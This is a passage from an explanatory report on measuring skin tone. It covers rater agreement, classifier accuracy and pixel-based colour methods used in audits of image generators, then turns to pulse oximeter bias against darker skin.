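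Researchers usually measure disagreement on a numbered scale as the squared distance between two labels, so a one-step difference counts as 1 and a two-step difference as 4. Suppose that, of every 100 pairs of labels, 39 match, 49 are one step apart and 12 are two steps apart. The average squared distance is then 0.97. If raters chose at random among ten equally common steps, the average would be 16.5, because one rater would often choose a very light tone and the other a very dark one. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.97/16.5, or 0.94.

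Alpha also depends on the mix of skin tones in the pictures. If the labels covered only three neighbouring steps, each equally common, the average squared distance between two random labels would be 1.33. The same 39, 49 and 12 pairs would then give an alpha of 0.27. Matias and colleagues chose equal numbers of people from all ten steps, which favours a high alpha. An auditor whose generator produces mostly people at steps 3 to 5 can expect a much lower alpha from equally careful raters.

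Raters can also differ consistently even when alpha is high. Suppose one rater spreads a set of people evenly over steps 1 to 9, and another always chooses one step darker. Their ratings are always exactly one step apart, and alpha is 0.93. The first rater puts 33 percent of the people at steps 7 to 10, and the second puts 44 percent there.

The most useful figure for an audit that reports this share is how often two raters' labels for the same person fall on opposite sides of the boundary between steps 6 and 7, in each direction. An auditor can count these disagreements in a confusion matrix of the two raters' labels. Alpha is more useful for an audit that only ranks people from light to dark, for example to correlate skin tone with the income mentioned in a prompt.

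### What one-step errors do to a share

Suppose a generator draws 1,000 people, and viewers would place 80 of them at steps 7 to 10. Two classifiers each label 40 percent of the people correctly. The balanced classifier labels 30 percent one step too light and 30 percent one step too dark, while the dark-leaning classifier labels 10 percent one step too light and 50 percent one step too dark. Both have an off-by-one accuracy of 100 percent.

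| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 20 | 120 | 220 | 220 | 180 | 160 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Balanced | 50 | 120 | 190 | 208 | 186 | 130 | 70 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 116 |
| Dark-leaning | 22 | 80 | 170 | 216 | 198 | 158 | 98 | 29 | 15 | 14 | 156 |

The balanced classifier places 11.6 percent of people at steps 7 to 10, although the true share is 8 percent. It errs toward lighter and darker steps equally often, but 160 people are at step 6 and only 40 are at step 7, so it moves 48 people into the darker group and only 12 out of it. The dark-leaning classifier places 15.6 percent at steps 7 to 10, almost twice the true share.

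A classifier can mislabel a person at step 1 of the scale only as darker, and a person at step 10 only as lighter. (In the table, people at these two steps keep the correct label when an error would have taken them off the scale.) If one generator drew only people at step 1 and another only people at step 10, the balanced classifier would give their images average labels of 1.3 and 9.7, understating the difference between the generators. Counts at the end steps are also unreliable, since 36 of the 50 people whom the balanced classifier puts at step 1 belong at step 2.

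These errors are hard to correct with the formula for two groups, because class accuracies for grouped steps can differ between generators even when the classifier has the same error rate at each step for both. The balanced classifier puts 68 of the 80 darker people in the right group, a class accuracy of 85 percent. If another generator drew its 80 darker people at steps 9 and 10, the same classifier would put all 80 in the right group.

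### SkinToneNet and earlier classifiers

Matias and colleagues used their labels to train SkinToneNet, a standard image-recognition network that assigns one of the ten steps. They tested it alongside earlier tools on their own test pictures and on two other datasets, MST-E and FACET (a collection of photographs for fairness tests). The table gives the percentage of labels that were exactly right, followed by the percentage within one step.

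| Classifier | Own test set | MST-E | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinToneNet | 43 / 87 | 40 / 86 | 27 / 70 |
| LabNet | 36 / 79 | 25 / 63 | 21 / 58 |
| VehicleNet | 38 / 75 | 19 / 63 | 22 / 60 |
| stone | 12 / 28 | 14 / 45 | 6 / 22 |
| Random guessing | 10 / 28 | 10 / 28 | 10 / 28 |

On its own test set, SkinToneNet's labels are about as close to the main annotator's as the other two annotators' labels are. On FACET, 30 percent of its labels are wrong by at least two steps. Some of the drop in accuracy may be because the two sets of annotators used the scale differently. The 87 percent result on SkinToneNet's own test set may not carry over to generated images either.

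The widely used package "stone", which computes skin colour from pixels, does no better than guessing on the main test set and worse than guessing on FACET. The pixel-based algorithm from Groh and colleagues' dermatology study, tested with six classes, was right 19 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A few results in the paper need checking. For example, it lists stone as exactly right on 14 percent of images from the video dataset Casual Conversations v2 but within one step on only 7 percent, which is impossible because every exact match is also within one step.

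Matias and colleagues also built a simpler classifier, SkinToneCCV, from colour statistics of the skin. It tended to assign the labels that were common in its training data, especially steps 2 and 7. An auditor who used it could find clusters at those steps even if the skin tones in the generated images did not cluster there.

When SkinToneNet is given only the segmented skin instead of the whole image, its off-by-one accuracy, weighted to count rare steps most, falls from 90 to 76 percent. The researchers suggest that the surroundings help the network account for lighting. Maps of the image regions that most influence its predictions are centred on the face and nearby skin, which is some evidence that it doesn't rely only on the background. An auditor could test this directly by placing the same generated face in an office and a kitchen and comparing the labels.

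The researchers then ran SkinToneNet on popular face datasets, including CelebA and VGGFace2, and found that none had a substantial share of people at steps 6 to 10. One-step errors that are equally likely in either direction usually make a small group look bigger when it borders a larger one, so they probably don't explain this shortage. SkinToneNet could have exaggerated the shortage if it tends to label people too light.

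### Identity leakage and near-perfect scores

Some earlier papers reported skin tone classifiers with about 99 percent accuracy, although people often disagree about the exact step on the scale. Matias and colleagues attribute such results largely to identity leakage, where pictures of the same person appear in both the training and test sets.

Their own dataset has about 12 pictures per person, and all of a person's pictures have the same label. If researchers randomly choose 80 percent of the pictures for training, almost everyone with several pictures will appear in both the training and test sets. A network can then score well without learning much about skin tone, by recognising a person's face or the wall behind them and repeating the label it saw in training.

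The researchers measured the effect by training SkinToneNet on a random split of pictures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each of the ten steps, was 90.5 percent on the ordinary test set but 35.6 percent on pictures of 100 people absent from training. SkinToneCCV's balanced accuracy fell from 88.9 to 16.8 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers instead kept all of each person's pictures on one side of the split, SkinToneNet scored 44.9 percent on the test set and 40.0 percent on the 100 new people.

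A similar problem could affect auditors who train a classifier on generated images, because a generator may produce nearly the same face many times for one prompt. Auditors can reduce the risk by keeping all images from a prompt in the same set, either training or test.

### A scale built from measured skin

Monk's colours came from research on how people experience skin tone, and critics object that the colours are not based on colour measurement. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, write that the method behind the ten colours is "not publicly known". Black Enterprise reported that the scale was made with Photoshop and other digital art tools.

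Cook and colleagues built an alternative, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, from 2,517 facial measurements taken with a calibrated colour meter. Its ten steps are evenly spaced in lightness from 70 down to 20, and each has the hue and colour strength typical of skin at that lightness. They asked 1,523 people to rate photographs of eight individuals, each taken with one of three cameras. Half the raters used the Monk scale and half used the new one.

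| Result | Monk scale | Colorimetric scale |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a colour error below 15 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Consistency of ratings (1 is perfect) | 0.81–0.89 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Skin lightness covered by one step | 8.5 points | 6.1 points |

The colour error is the CIELAB distance between a step's colour and the measured skin colour of the people raters assigned to that step. The two sides of one person's face differ by about 3.5 on average, so an error of 15 is large. The Monk scale was least accurate for lighter skin.

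The new scale did better on colour accuracy partly because the laboratory designed it from the same kind of measurements that it used in the test. Colour accuracy also matters less for generated people, who have no skin to measure. The scale's higher consistency and finer steps would still help an auditor, but switching scales would mean choosing a new cutoff between lighter and darker skin, because the same step number stands for different colours on the two scales.

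Which scale people preferred depended on the background. When 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin, every racial group preferred the new scale on a grey background, but Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers preferred Monk's on a white one. The white background also lowered the Monk step volunteers chose by 0.7 on average. Auditors should therefore show every rater the scale on the same background.

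The most serious finding for audits is that, on both scales, raters placed people who identified as Black about two steps darker than people who identified as White when the colour meter showed their skin to be equally light. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this, and averaging about 250 ratings per image did not remove the effect. Recruiting raters from several regions, as Schumann and colleagues advise, may balance out cultural differences, but it can't remove a bias that all the raters share.

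The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only eight faces, and just two pairs closely matched a Black and a White person on skin lightness. The volunteers' ratings of themselves support the direction of the effect. At the same measured lightness, Black volunteers rated themselves about 1.2 Monk steps higher than White volunteers did.

A two-step shift can move many people across the line between lighter and darker skin. If a generator started drawing more people whom viewers see as Black, its skin tone scores could become darker even if the skin in its pictures stayed the same. This weakens the case for skin tone as an alternative to racial categories. An auditor who wants to know what viewers perceive could still accept the labels, but should not present them as independent of race. A classifier trained on human labels may learn the same bias. Matias and colleagues told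 their annotators to ignore race, but this may not have prevented the bias.

Human raters were much better at allowing for exposure. In Cook and colleagues' study, the lightness of the same faces differed by about 23 points on average between pictures from two of the cameras, but the ratings changed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 points.

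## Skin colour measured from pixels

Software can also measure skin colour from an image's pixels. This costs almost nothing per picture, gives the same result every time, and avoids the bias that Cook and colleagues found in human raters, who saw Black people's skin as darker than White people's skin of equal lightness. But a pixel's colour depends on the light as well as the skin. Howard and colleagues found large differences in measured skin colour between photographs of the same person from different cameras, and an image generator produces the lighting as well as the face.

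### Lightness, yellowness and the typology angle

Most of these methods convert pixels to CIELAB, a colour space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. Its three coordinates are lightness (L*), a*, which runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b*, which runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

The individual typology angle (ITA) combines lightness and yellowness:

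ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The last factor converts the angle to degrees. A higher angle means lighter skin, and researchers usually divide the angles into six classes:

| Class | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

*Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) describes a common conversion in which ITA values above 28° count as Fitzpatrick types I to III and lower values as types IV to VI. It also points out that the inventors of ITA based it on how Caucasian skin tans. The inventors acknowledged that an index for other populations should include a*.

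Suppose a generated face has L* = 60 and b* = 18. Its ITA is arctan(10/18), or 29°, which is in the intermediate class. If the generator renders the same face with a slightly darker exposure, so that L* = 55, the angle falls to 15.5°. If it keeps the original exposure but adds a warmer tint, so that b* = 24, the angle falls to 22.6°. Either change moves the same person into the tan class and from the "lighter" half of an audit to the "darker" half. This face is so close to the boundary that a drop in L* of less than half a point would reclassify it.

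Coloured light can put a face in the wrong skin-colour class. Strong blue light, for example, may make b* negative. A face with L* = 60 and b* = −5 has an ITA of −63°, which puts it in the darkest class even though the light has not made it any darker.

Some auditors use lightness alone. Thong and colleagues count skin as light when L* is above 60. A face with L* = 58 and b* = 14 is dark by that rule but light by ITA (29.7°), so two audits can classify the same pixels differently.

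### How Balestri's audit measures skin

Balestri took unusual care to separate skin colour from lighting in the audit's 3,200 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5.

The first step adjusts contrast with an algorithm that spreads out the lightness values within each small area of the picture. Balestri blends the result half and half with the original to limit artefacts. This evens out harsh shadows, but it can also bring very light and very dark faces closer in lightness, because the algorithm relies more on how a pixel compares with its neighbours than on its absolute lightness.

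The next step is white balance, which removes a colour cast such as the yellow of a lamp. Ordinary methods assume that the average colour of a picture should be grey, which fails when a face fills most of the frame. Balestri instead treats the brightest background pixels as white and corrects the whole picture to match. This works if the background contains something white. If its brightest part is a cream wall, with red, green and blue values of 255, 240 and 210, the correction would treat the cream as coloured light and remove it from the face too. Skin with values of 200, 160 and 135 would become 200, 170 and 164. Its b* would drop from 19 to 7, and its L* would rise from 69 to 72. If the correction also scales the background up to full white, it would brighten every face in front of a grey backdrop.

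To mark out the skin, the software then locates 468 points on the face, draws an outline around them, extends it up the forehead, and excludes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. The remaining area includes the cheeks and any blush on them.

To reduce this area to one colour, a clustering algorithm sorts the skin pixels into four groups of similar colour. Balestri takes the largest group, adds the next largest as needed to cover at least 36 percent of the skin, and averages them. This keeps small highlights and deep shadows from affecting the result, but when a face is lit from one side, the result can be sensitive to the cutoff. Suppose four groups hold 38, 30, 20 and 12 percent of the skin, with L* values of 68, 58, 48 and 38. The first group passes the cutoff alone, so the result is 68. If the first two groups held 35 and 33 percent instead, they would be averaged to give 63. A plain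 average of all the skin would be about 57 in both cases.

Finally, the software finds the nearest colour on each of three scales: Monk, Fitzpatrick and PERLA, which has eleven steps numbered from dark to light. Balestri names two different distance measures for this comparison. The one in the section on the scales and in a figure caption is Euclidean distance in CIELAB, the straight-line distance between two colours. The one in the implementation notes is CIEDE2000, a later formula that adjusts the distance to fit human judgements of colour more closely.

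The choice of distance formula can change which Monk step a face is assigned. For example, a bright, slightly pink face with L* = 81, a* = 14 and b* = 12 is closest to step 5 of the ten Monk colours that Google publishes by Euclidean distance, but closest to step 2 by CIEDE2000.

Such jumps are possible because the Monk colours are unevenly spaced. Steps 1 to 4 all have an L* of about 88 or more. Step 5 is at 78, step 6 at 55, and the last four run from 42 down to 15. In *INFELM*, a fairness benchmark from TikTok, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified the same problem in RGB values, where steps 5 and 6 take up so much of the range that nearest-colour matching tends to assign most faces to them.

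*Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) reports an average L* between 61.5 and 65.9 in three common face datasets, close to the midpoint of 66.5 between steps 5 and 6. Small changes in exposure will therefore move many faces across the cutoff in an audit that counts steps 6 to 10 as dark, as Maurya and colleagues do.

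Using several scales does not solve this problem. Balestri's Monk and PERLA results agree, but both come from the same measured colour, so an error in that colour affects both. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) labels faces from four generators by Fitzpatrick type and reports consistent results on the Monk scale. This consistency is evidence that the findings do not depend on the choice of categories, but testing whether the labels match what viewers see requires human ratings. Balestri inspected the colour-corrected pictures by eye and found that most looked natural, but did not compare the skin tone labels with such ratings.

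### Almost all "white", but different in colour

DeepFace labelled 96.4 percent of the 3,200 faces as white, with almost no difference between the generators. The colour measurements separated them clearly, most of all for the prompt "a person":

| Result | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled white, all prompts | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Labelled women, "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
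| Average Monk step, "a person" | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| Fitzpatrick types I and II, "a person" | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, "a person" | 0.2% | 17.9% |

An auditor would conclude from the race labels alone that the generators depict nearly the same mix of people, but from the Fitzpatrick labels alone that Gemini depicts darker-skinned people far more often.

Both sets of labels could be accurate. A race classifier sorts faces by features including shape and colour, and its "white" category covers many skin tones. Once almost every face is in that category, the share labelled white can hardly reflect differences in skin tone among them. The colour measurement does reflect those differences, but it is also affected by lighting, tint and makeup. Gemini may draw white people with darker skin, or it may draw similar people in warmer light.

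Balestri suggests that makeup and lighting explain part of the gap between Gemini and GPT. In both generators' images, women's skin measured darker than men's. The women often wore blush and other warm-toned makeup, while the men more often appeared in flat or cool light. Gemini generated mostly women and GPT mostly men, so the makeup would make Gemini's faces measure darker.

The results for individual prompts give this explanation only limited support. GPT's lightest average skin tone, 3.42, came from "someone", the prompt that gave the most women (72.5 percent). Its darkest, 3.85, came from "an individual", which gave 8 percent women. Gemini produced about 99 percent women for both "a person" and "someone", but the averages were 5.14 and 4.49, so something besides the share of women must differ between these prompts. An auditor could test for makeup by measuring the forehead and cheeks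 separately, since blush goes mainly on the cheeks.

The spacing of the Monk colours may account for more of the gap. GPT's standard deviation for "a person" is 1.48 steps. An even split between steps 2 and 5 would give an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, almost exactly the published figures. Other mixtures could give the same figures, but the bright pink face above shows how a small change in colour could move a face between steps 2 and 5. If many of GPT's faces are close to the boundary between those steps, the gap of 1.6 steps could come from a much smaller difference in colour.

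GPT's averages also look too light for real skin. A face needs an L* of about 80, depending on its tint, to fall on steps 1 to 4. Sommers and colleagues measured an average L* of 68 on the inner arms of women with the palest skin type. A large share of GPT's faces must therefore have been brighter than that, because of bright lighting in the pictures, Balestri's corrections or both.

Balestri's broader conclusion, that both generators produce light-skinned white people by default, does not depend on these details. The race labels support it regardless of white balance, and even the Gemini prompt that produced the darkest skin gave few faces darker than Fitzpatrick type IV. The comparison between the generators is much less certain.

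### Trying to remove the light

No method can recover skin colour from face pixels alone. A pixel's brightness is roughly the fraction of light the skin reflects multiplied by the amount of light falling on it. Skin that reflects 40 percent of the light therefore produces the same pixel as skin that reflects 50 percent of a light four-fifths as strong. Software has to guess the lighting from other clues, such as the background.

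For *DALL-Eval*, an early audit, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2023) generated nine pictures for each of 252 prompts, most of which combined "a person", "a man" or "a woman" with one of 83 professions. Their skin-colour measurements depended on an estimate of the lighting, which software called TRUST made from the whole scene. TRUST also produced an albedo map, an estimate of the skin's colour without the light. The researchers computed ITA from this map and chose the closest step on the Monk scale.

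The three generators that Cho and colleagues tested had almost identical average skin tones, between 5.13 and 5.19, and hardly any profession differed from the others. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, "farmer" had the darkest average, at 5.92. Cho and colleagues concluded that the generators underrepresent very light and very dark skin.

The appendix to *DALL-Eval* reports results that are hard to reconcile with the main paper's description of its automated methods as "highly correlated with human evaluation". Two annotators, trained on the MST-E photographs, rated the skin tone in 78 pictures from Stable Diffusion, and the researchers compared several methods with these ratings, counting an answer as correct if it was within one step. Averaging the face's raw colours was 8.5 percent accurate. The method chosen for the audit, which corrects for lighting, was 25.4 percent accurate and was wrong by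 2.25 steps on average. Choosing steps at random would be about 28 percent accurate.

The uniform averages probably come from the conversion to Monk steps. The published colours for steps 4, 5 and 6 have ITAs of 65°, 50° and 11°, so any face between about 31° and 57° is closest to step 5. That range includes the whole "light" class and most of the "intermediate" one. The annotators placed about 70 percent of the 78 faces two or three steps away from the step the software assigned. If the software assigned step 5 to most of them, the annotators saw much lighter or darker skin than the audit reported.

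Lighting correction may also work less well for some people than for others. *True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) took skin colours from 827 studio photographs, with and without TRUST, and applied them to a three-dimensional character. The best method depended on the person's skin tone, and colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. One cause, which TRUST's developers had warned about, is that software tends to mistake dark skin for lighter skin that is dimly lit.

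A three-dimensional character has a skin texture with a definite colour, which the software then lights. The image generators in these audits produce the final pixels directly, without a separate skin texture. An albedo map estimates skin colour with the lighting removed, but a generated face has no underlying colour to compare the estimate with, so users can check it only against the colour viewers infer.

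Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, collected viewers' judgements of skin tone for 7,299 images, about three-quarters of them generated by FLUX.1-dev. Six annotators judged each person's "true" skin tone, allowing for the lighting, and an image was kept only if at least four agreed. In one image, a woman stands in strong red light, but the annotators labelled her "pale" because of a less brightly lit patch of her face. If her image was generated, the label describes the skin tone viewers infer, which is the perceived attribute that most audits need.

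On Lu's images, a pixel method based on the individual typology angle (ITA) matched the annotators' labels 24.8 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing among six classes. Five vision-language models matched 40 to 49 percent, although they often mistook medium tones for lighter ones. By squared error, which penalises large mistakes most, the pixel method did about as badly as random guessing. Lu deliberately included difficult lighting, so the pixel method should do better on plain portraits. Lu also excluded images on which the annotators disagreed, so viewers are more likely to agree on those that remain.

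Classifiers trained on human labels can do much better. Jin and colleagues tested three methods on generated faces with human Monk labels, allowing an error of one step. An earlier method that used only pixels reached 36 percent precision, a general-purpose vision model that matched faces to written descriptions of the steps reached 30 percent, and their own classifier reached 90 percent. Besides skin pixels, their classifier uses facial features learned from generated pictures of six groups, such as European, African and South Asian people. These features help when lighting distorts skin colour, but they also allow the classifier to infer skin tone from apparent ethnicity. Its results may match raters' labels partly because it has learned their racial bias, so an auditor who gains accuracy by using it could lose the main advantage of measuring colour directly.

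### Hue as a second dimension

Scales from light to dark leave out differences between redder and yellower skin. Thong and colleagues measure this second dimension with the hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

"Beyond Skin Tone" (Thong et al., 2023) measures skin colour by hue angle as well as lightness (L*). A hue angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow, and the paper classes skin as "red" up to 55° and "yellow" above it. It pairs hue with L* instead of the individual typology angle (ITA) because hue and ITA both depend on b*, the blue-yellow coordinate.

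Among 70,000 photographs in FFHQ, a popular face dataset, 33.7 percent showed dark skin under a rule based on L*, a measure of lightness, but only 4.7 percent showed skin that was both dark and yellow. Two generators trained on FFHQ reproduced this pattern closely, with dark, yellow skin in 4.8 percent of 10,000 pictures from one and 4.6 percent of 10,000 from the other. An audit of lightness alone would have missed how rare such skin was. But lighting affects measured hue at least as much as measured lightness. A warm lamp adds yellow to every face, and blush adds red.

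Thong and colleagues also found that skin colour affects gender labels. They used a generator to make the faces in 30,000 celebrity photographs lighter or darker, then ran four gender classifiers on the edited images. All four labelled more men as women when the skin was lighter. FairFace correctly labelled 87.6 percent of men with lightened skin and 96.6 percent with darkened skin, while its accuracy on women stayed above 98 percent. The editing sometimes changed other details, such as the background, so skin colour may not be the only cause.

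An effect of this size could distort the results of a gender audit. Suppose two generators both produced 50 percent women, one with the lightened faces and the other with the darkened ones. FairFace would classify 56 percent of the first generator's faces as women and 51 percent of the second's. If a new version of a generator only brightened its portraits, it could appear to produce more women.

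### Skin tone and stigma in Stable Diffusion

Wilson and colleagues used both dimensions to study how Stable Diffusion depicts 93 stigmatized identities, meaning traits that a society devalues, such as a criminal record, a disability or a mental illness. They made 50 pictures per identity with each of three versions of the model. To reduce the influence of lighting, every prompt asked for a "neutral background" and "daylight".

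Average L* for the stigmatized identities fell from 66.6 in version 1.5 to 57.4 in SDXL, which Wilson and colleagues interpret as a growing association between stigma and dark skin. But L* fell almost as much, from 66.8 to 58.3, for the prompt that mentioned only "a person", so the difference between the two kinds of prompt grew by less than one point. SDXL may generate darker-skinned people in general, or it may render its images darker.

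Comparing each prompt with the plain one removes any change in exposure that affects all pictures equally, and some large differences remain. Between version 2.1 and SDXL, L* for Black or African American people fell from 45.9 to 32.7, while L* for the plain prompt hardly changed. This is much better evidence that SDXL exaggerates a stereotype. For people described as working class or poor, L* fell from 52.9 to 38.1. This drop could reflect darker skin or a dimmer scene, because a generator may follow the request for daylight less well for some identities.

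Average hue moved toward yellow, from 42° to 52°. Wilson and colleagues describe this as 23.8 percent less red, but a percentage change in an angle depends on where the scale starts, so the change of 10 degrees is easier to interpret.

They also measured variety by each face's CIEDE2000 colour distance from the average for its prompt. For the plain prompt, the average distance fell from 8.0 in version 1.5 to 4.8 in SDXL. They cite research that people see skin colours less than about 5 apart as very similar or identical. SDXL's faces are clearly more alike in colour, but more uniform lighting would have the same effect, so the figures do not establish how much less varied the people are.

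### Race labels beside colour in the proxy-based audit

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) combined race labels with colour measurements. American courts accept that a surname or neighbourhood can stand in for race in discrimination cases. The study adapted this idea by prompting for people with particular surnames, home towns and occupations, then comparing the pictures with census data. It used 150 prompts with 100 pictures each on Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Every prompt asked for a plain portrait in the style of an identity photograph.

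Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each person's apparent race. On 300 pictures, its average kappa with two researchers was 0.715, compared with 0.786 between the researchers. Agreement among all three was much lower for the Hispanic category, at 0.463. The software measured skin colour by averaging all visible skin pixels and converting the result to CIELAB.

Race shares and skin tone again led to different conclusions about the same generators. Stable Diffusion's race shares were the furthest from the census, but its skin tones were the darkest and most varied. Among people labelled Black, average lightness (L*) was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. An auditor who only counted Black people would have missed the 18.6-point gap between Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which is larger than the gap between Fitzpatrick types IV and VI in Sommers and colleagues' measurements.

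Part of this gap could come from the labels. If Gemini relies on skin colour to label people Black, the average L* in that group depends on its cutoff. Suppose Gemini labelled several people with medium brown skin "Black" in Imagen's images but labelled similar people "Hispanic" in Stable Diffusion's. Imagen's Black group would then look lighter even if both generators drew the same people. An auditor could check for this by having viewers label a sample of brown-skinned faces from each generator.

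Asking a generator for identity photographs makes skin colours easier to compare, though Mucher and colleagues caution that lighting and shadows can still distort them. This format also removes differences in setting that an auditor may want to study. A generator might give lawyers and janitors the same skin tone in identity photographs, but show the janitors in darker surroundings when a user asks for an ordinary picture.

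### Apparent colour as a target

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) cites a study that decided against measuring skin tone in generated images because the estimates were "highly sensitive to generative model lighting conditions and shading". The paper's own experiments, on models that score how attractive an image is, also give a reason for caution. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates shifted ITA by 26.1° for faces from SDXL but by a statistically insignificant 0.2° for real photographs, so an apparent skin-tone preference in generated faces did not carry over to real ones.

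Thong and colleagues defend measuring apparent colour, the colour in the image, when testing computer vision systems, since that is what such systems receive. They leave a person's underlying skin colour to dermatology and cosmetics, where it affects treatment. The argument is even stronger for generated people, who have no underlying colour. Viewers see the finished picture, including its lighting and makeup. If a generator shows executives in bright light and prisoners in dim light, an auditor has good reason to report the difference in apparent colour, whether it comes from skin or lighting.

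If an audit is concerned with apparent colour, Balestri's white balance removes part of what it should measure, because the generator produces a warm tint just as it produces the shape of the face. The auditor should measure the original pixels and describe the result as the colour of the rendered face.

Most audits, however, make claims about people, such as the share with darker skin, and viewers do not judge skin colour by the average pixel. Cook and colleagues' raters largely allowed for differences in exposure, so viewers would probably recognise that a pale man in a dim picture is pale. The reference label for such claims has to be a human judgement, and the auditor needs hand labels for images from each generator.

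Auditors can also test how much their results depend on exposure by raising and lowering the L* of every face by 5 points, about the range in the ITA example, and recomputing the share of darker skin each time. If the ranking of two generators changes, an ordinary difference in lighting could explain the difference in skin tone between them.

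## Pulse oximeters and the measurement of skin tone in medicine

A generated face has no skin to measure, so auditors have to check its skin tone label against human judgements. Doctors can measure a patient's skin directly, and they can also measure the blood oxygen that a pulse oximeter estimates. The oximeter is a common device that clips onto a fingertip and shines light through it. Many oximeters give higher readings for people with darker skin, which can hide dangerously low oxygen.

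### How pigment can bias a reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs light differently with and without oxygen. As Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) explain in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, an oximeter uses two wavelengths, red light at 660 nanometres and infrared light at 940. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the finger, and the light passing through dips. The device divides each dip by the steady light level at that wavelength, then compares the two results:

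R = (red dip / red level) / (infrared dip / infrared level)

A higher R means less oxygen. The device converts R to a percentage with a calibration curve, which the manufacturer fits to readings from volunteers.

Dividing by the steady level would cancel the effect of pigment if the red light had a single wavelength. If melanin, the main skin pigment, blocks half of the light, a steady level of 100 units with a dip of 2 becomes 50 with a dip of 1, and the ratio is still 0.02. But most oximeters use LEDs, which emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less red light at longer wavelengths, so the red dip shrinks and the device overestimates the oxygen.

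Experiments support this account. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that, in live pigs, pigment made red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen. The pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* found that LED readings for people with dark and light skin moved further apart as their oxygen fell. A prototype with lasers, which emit a much narrower band of wavelengths, showed almost no difference between the two groups. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) also attributes the bias to broad-band light sources.

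### Hidden low oxygen in hospital records

Doctors check an oximeter by measuring the oxygen saturation of blood drawn from an artery with a laboratory analyser. In 2020, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* from doctors at the University of Michigan brought the problem wide attention. They used 10,789 pairs of oximeter readings and arterial measurements, taken within 10 minutes of each other, from the records of 1,333 White and 276 Black patients who were receiving oxygen.

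Occult hypoxaemia, defined as an arterial saturation below 88 percent despite a pulse oximeter reading of 92 to 96 percent, occurred in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7 percent) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6 percent). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation hardly changed the figures. In a second dataset, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the shares were 17.0 percent for Black patients and 6.2 percent for White patients.

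These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, so they depend on how common low oxygen was in each group as well as on the device. Suppose an oximeter misses 10 percent of low-oxygen cases in two groups and never raises a false alarm. If 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second have low oxygen, 2.4 percent of reassuring readings will be wrong in the first group and 1.1 percent in the second. The first group's percentage is about twice as high, even though the device detects low oxygen equally well in both groups.

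Different rates of low oxygen probably do not explain the whole gap. The Michigan doctors also calculated how well the readings separated patients with low oxygen from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* found errors related to self-reported ethnicity in 17 of 18 studies of hospital records, although the studies defined hidden low oxygen differently. The effect on patients' health is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions, though patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently did worse than those without it.

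The records included race but not skin colour. Race is a poor proxy for pigment because each racial group includes a wide range of skin tones. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* makes this point about Black and Asian Indian communities. Using race can understate a real effect of pigment by putting lighter- and darker-skinned people in the same group. It can also exaggerate the effect if the groups differ in something else that affects the reading, such as blood flow to the fingers.

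### Studies that measured patients' skin

The EquiOx study recorded the skin tone of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco on the Monk scale and with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures the light reflected by skin. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the oximeters usually read too low, by a median of 1.7 percentage points, and were closer to the arterial value in patients with darker skin. After adjustment, the difference between dark and light skin was half a percentage point. But a fifth of the readings were too high, which is the dangerous kind of error. These high readings were more likely in patients who had dark skin or were Black, and in patients with diabetes, poor blood flow or low oxygen.

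Martin and colleagues ran a larger study, EXAKT, in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to Covid patients to use at home, and collected 11,018 paired measurements from 903 patients. They measured skin colour on the back of each patient's hand with a spectrophotometer and converted the result to the individual typology angle (ITA), a colour index on which a lower angle means darker skin.

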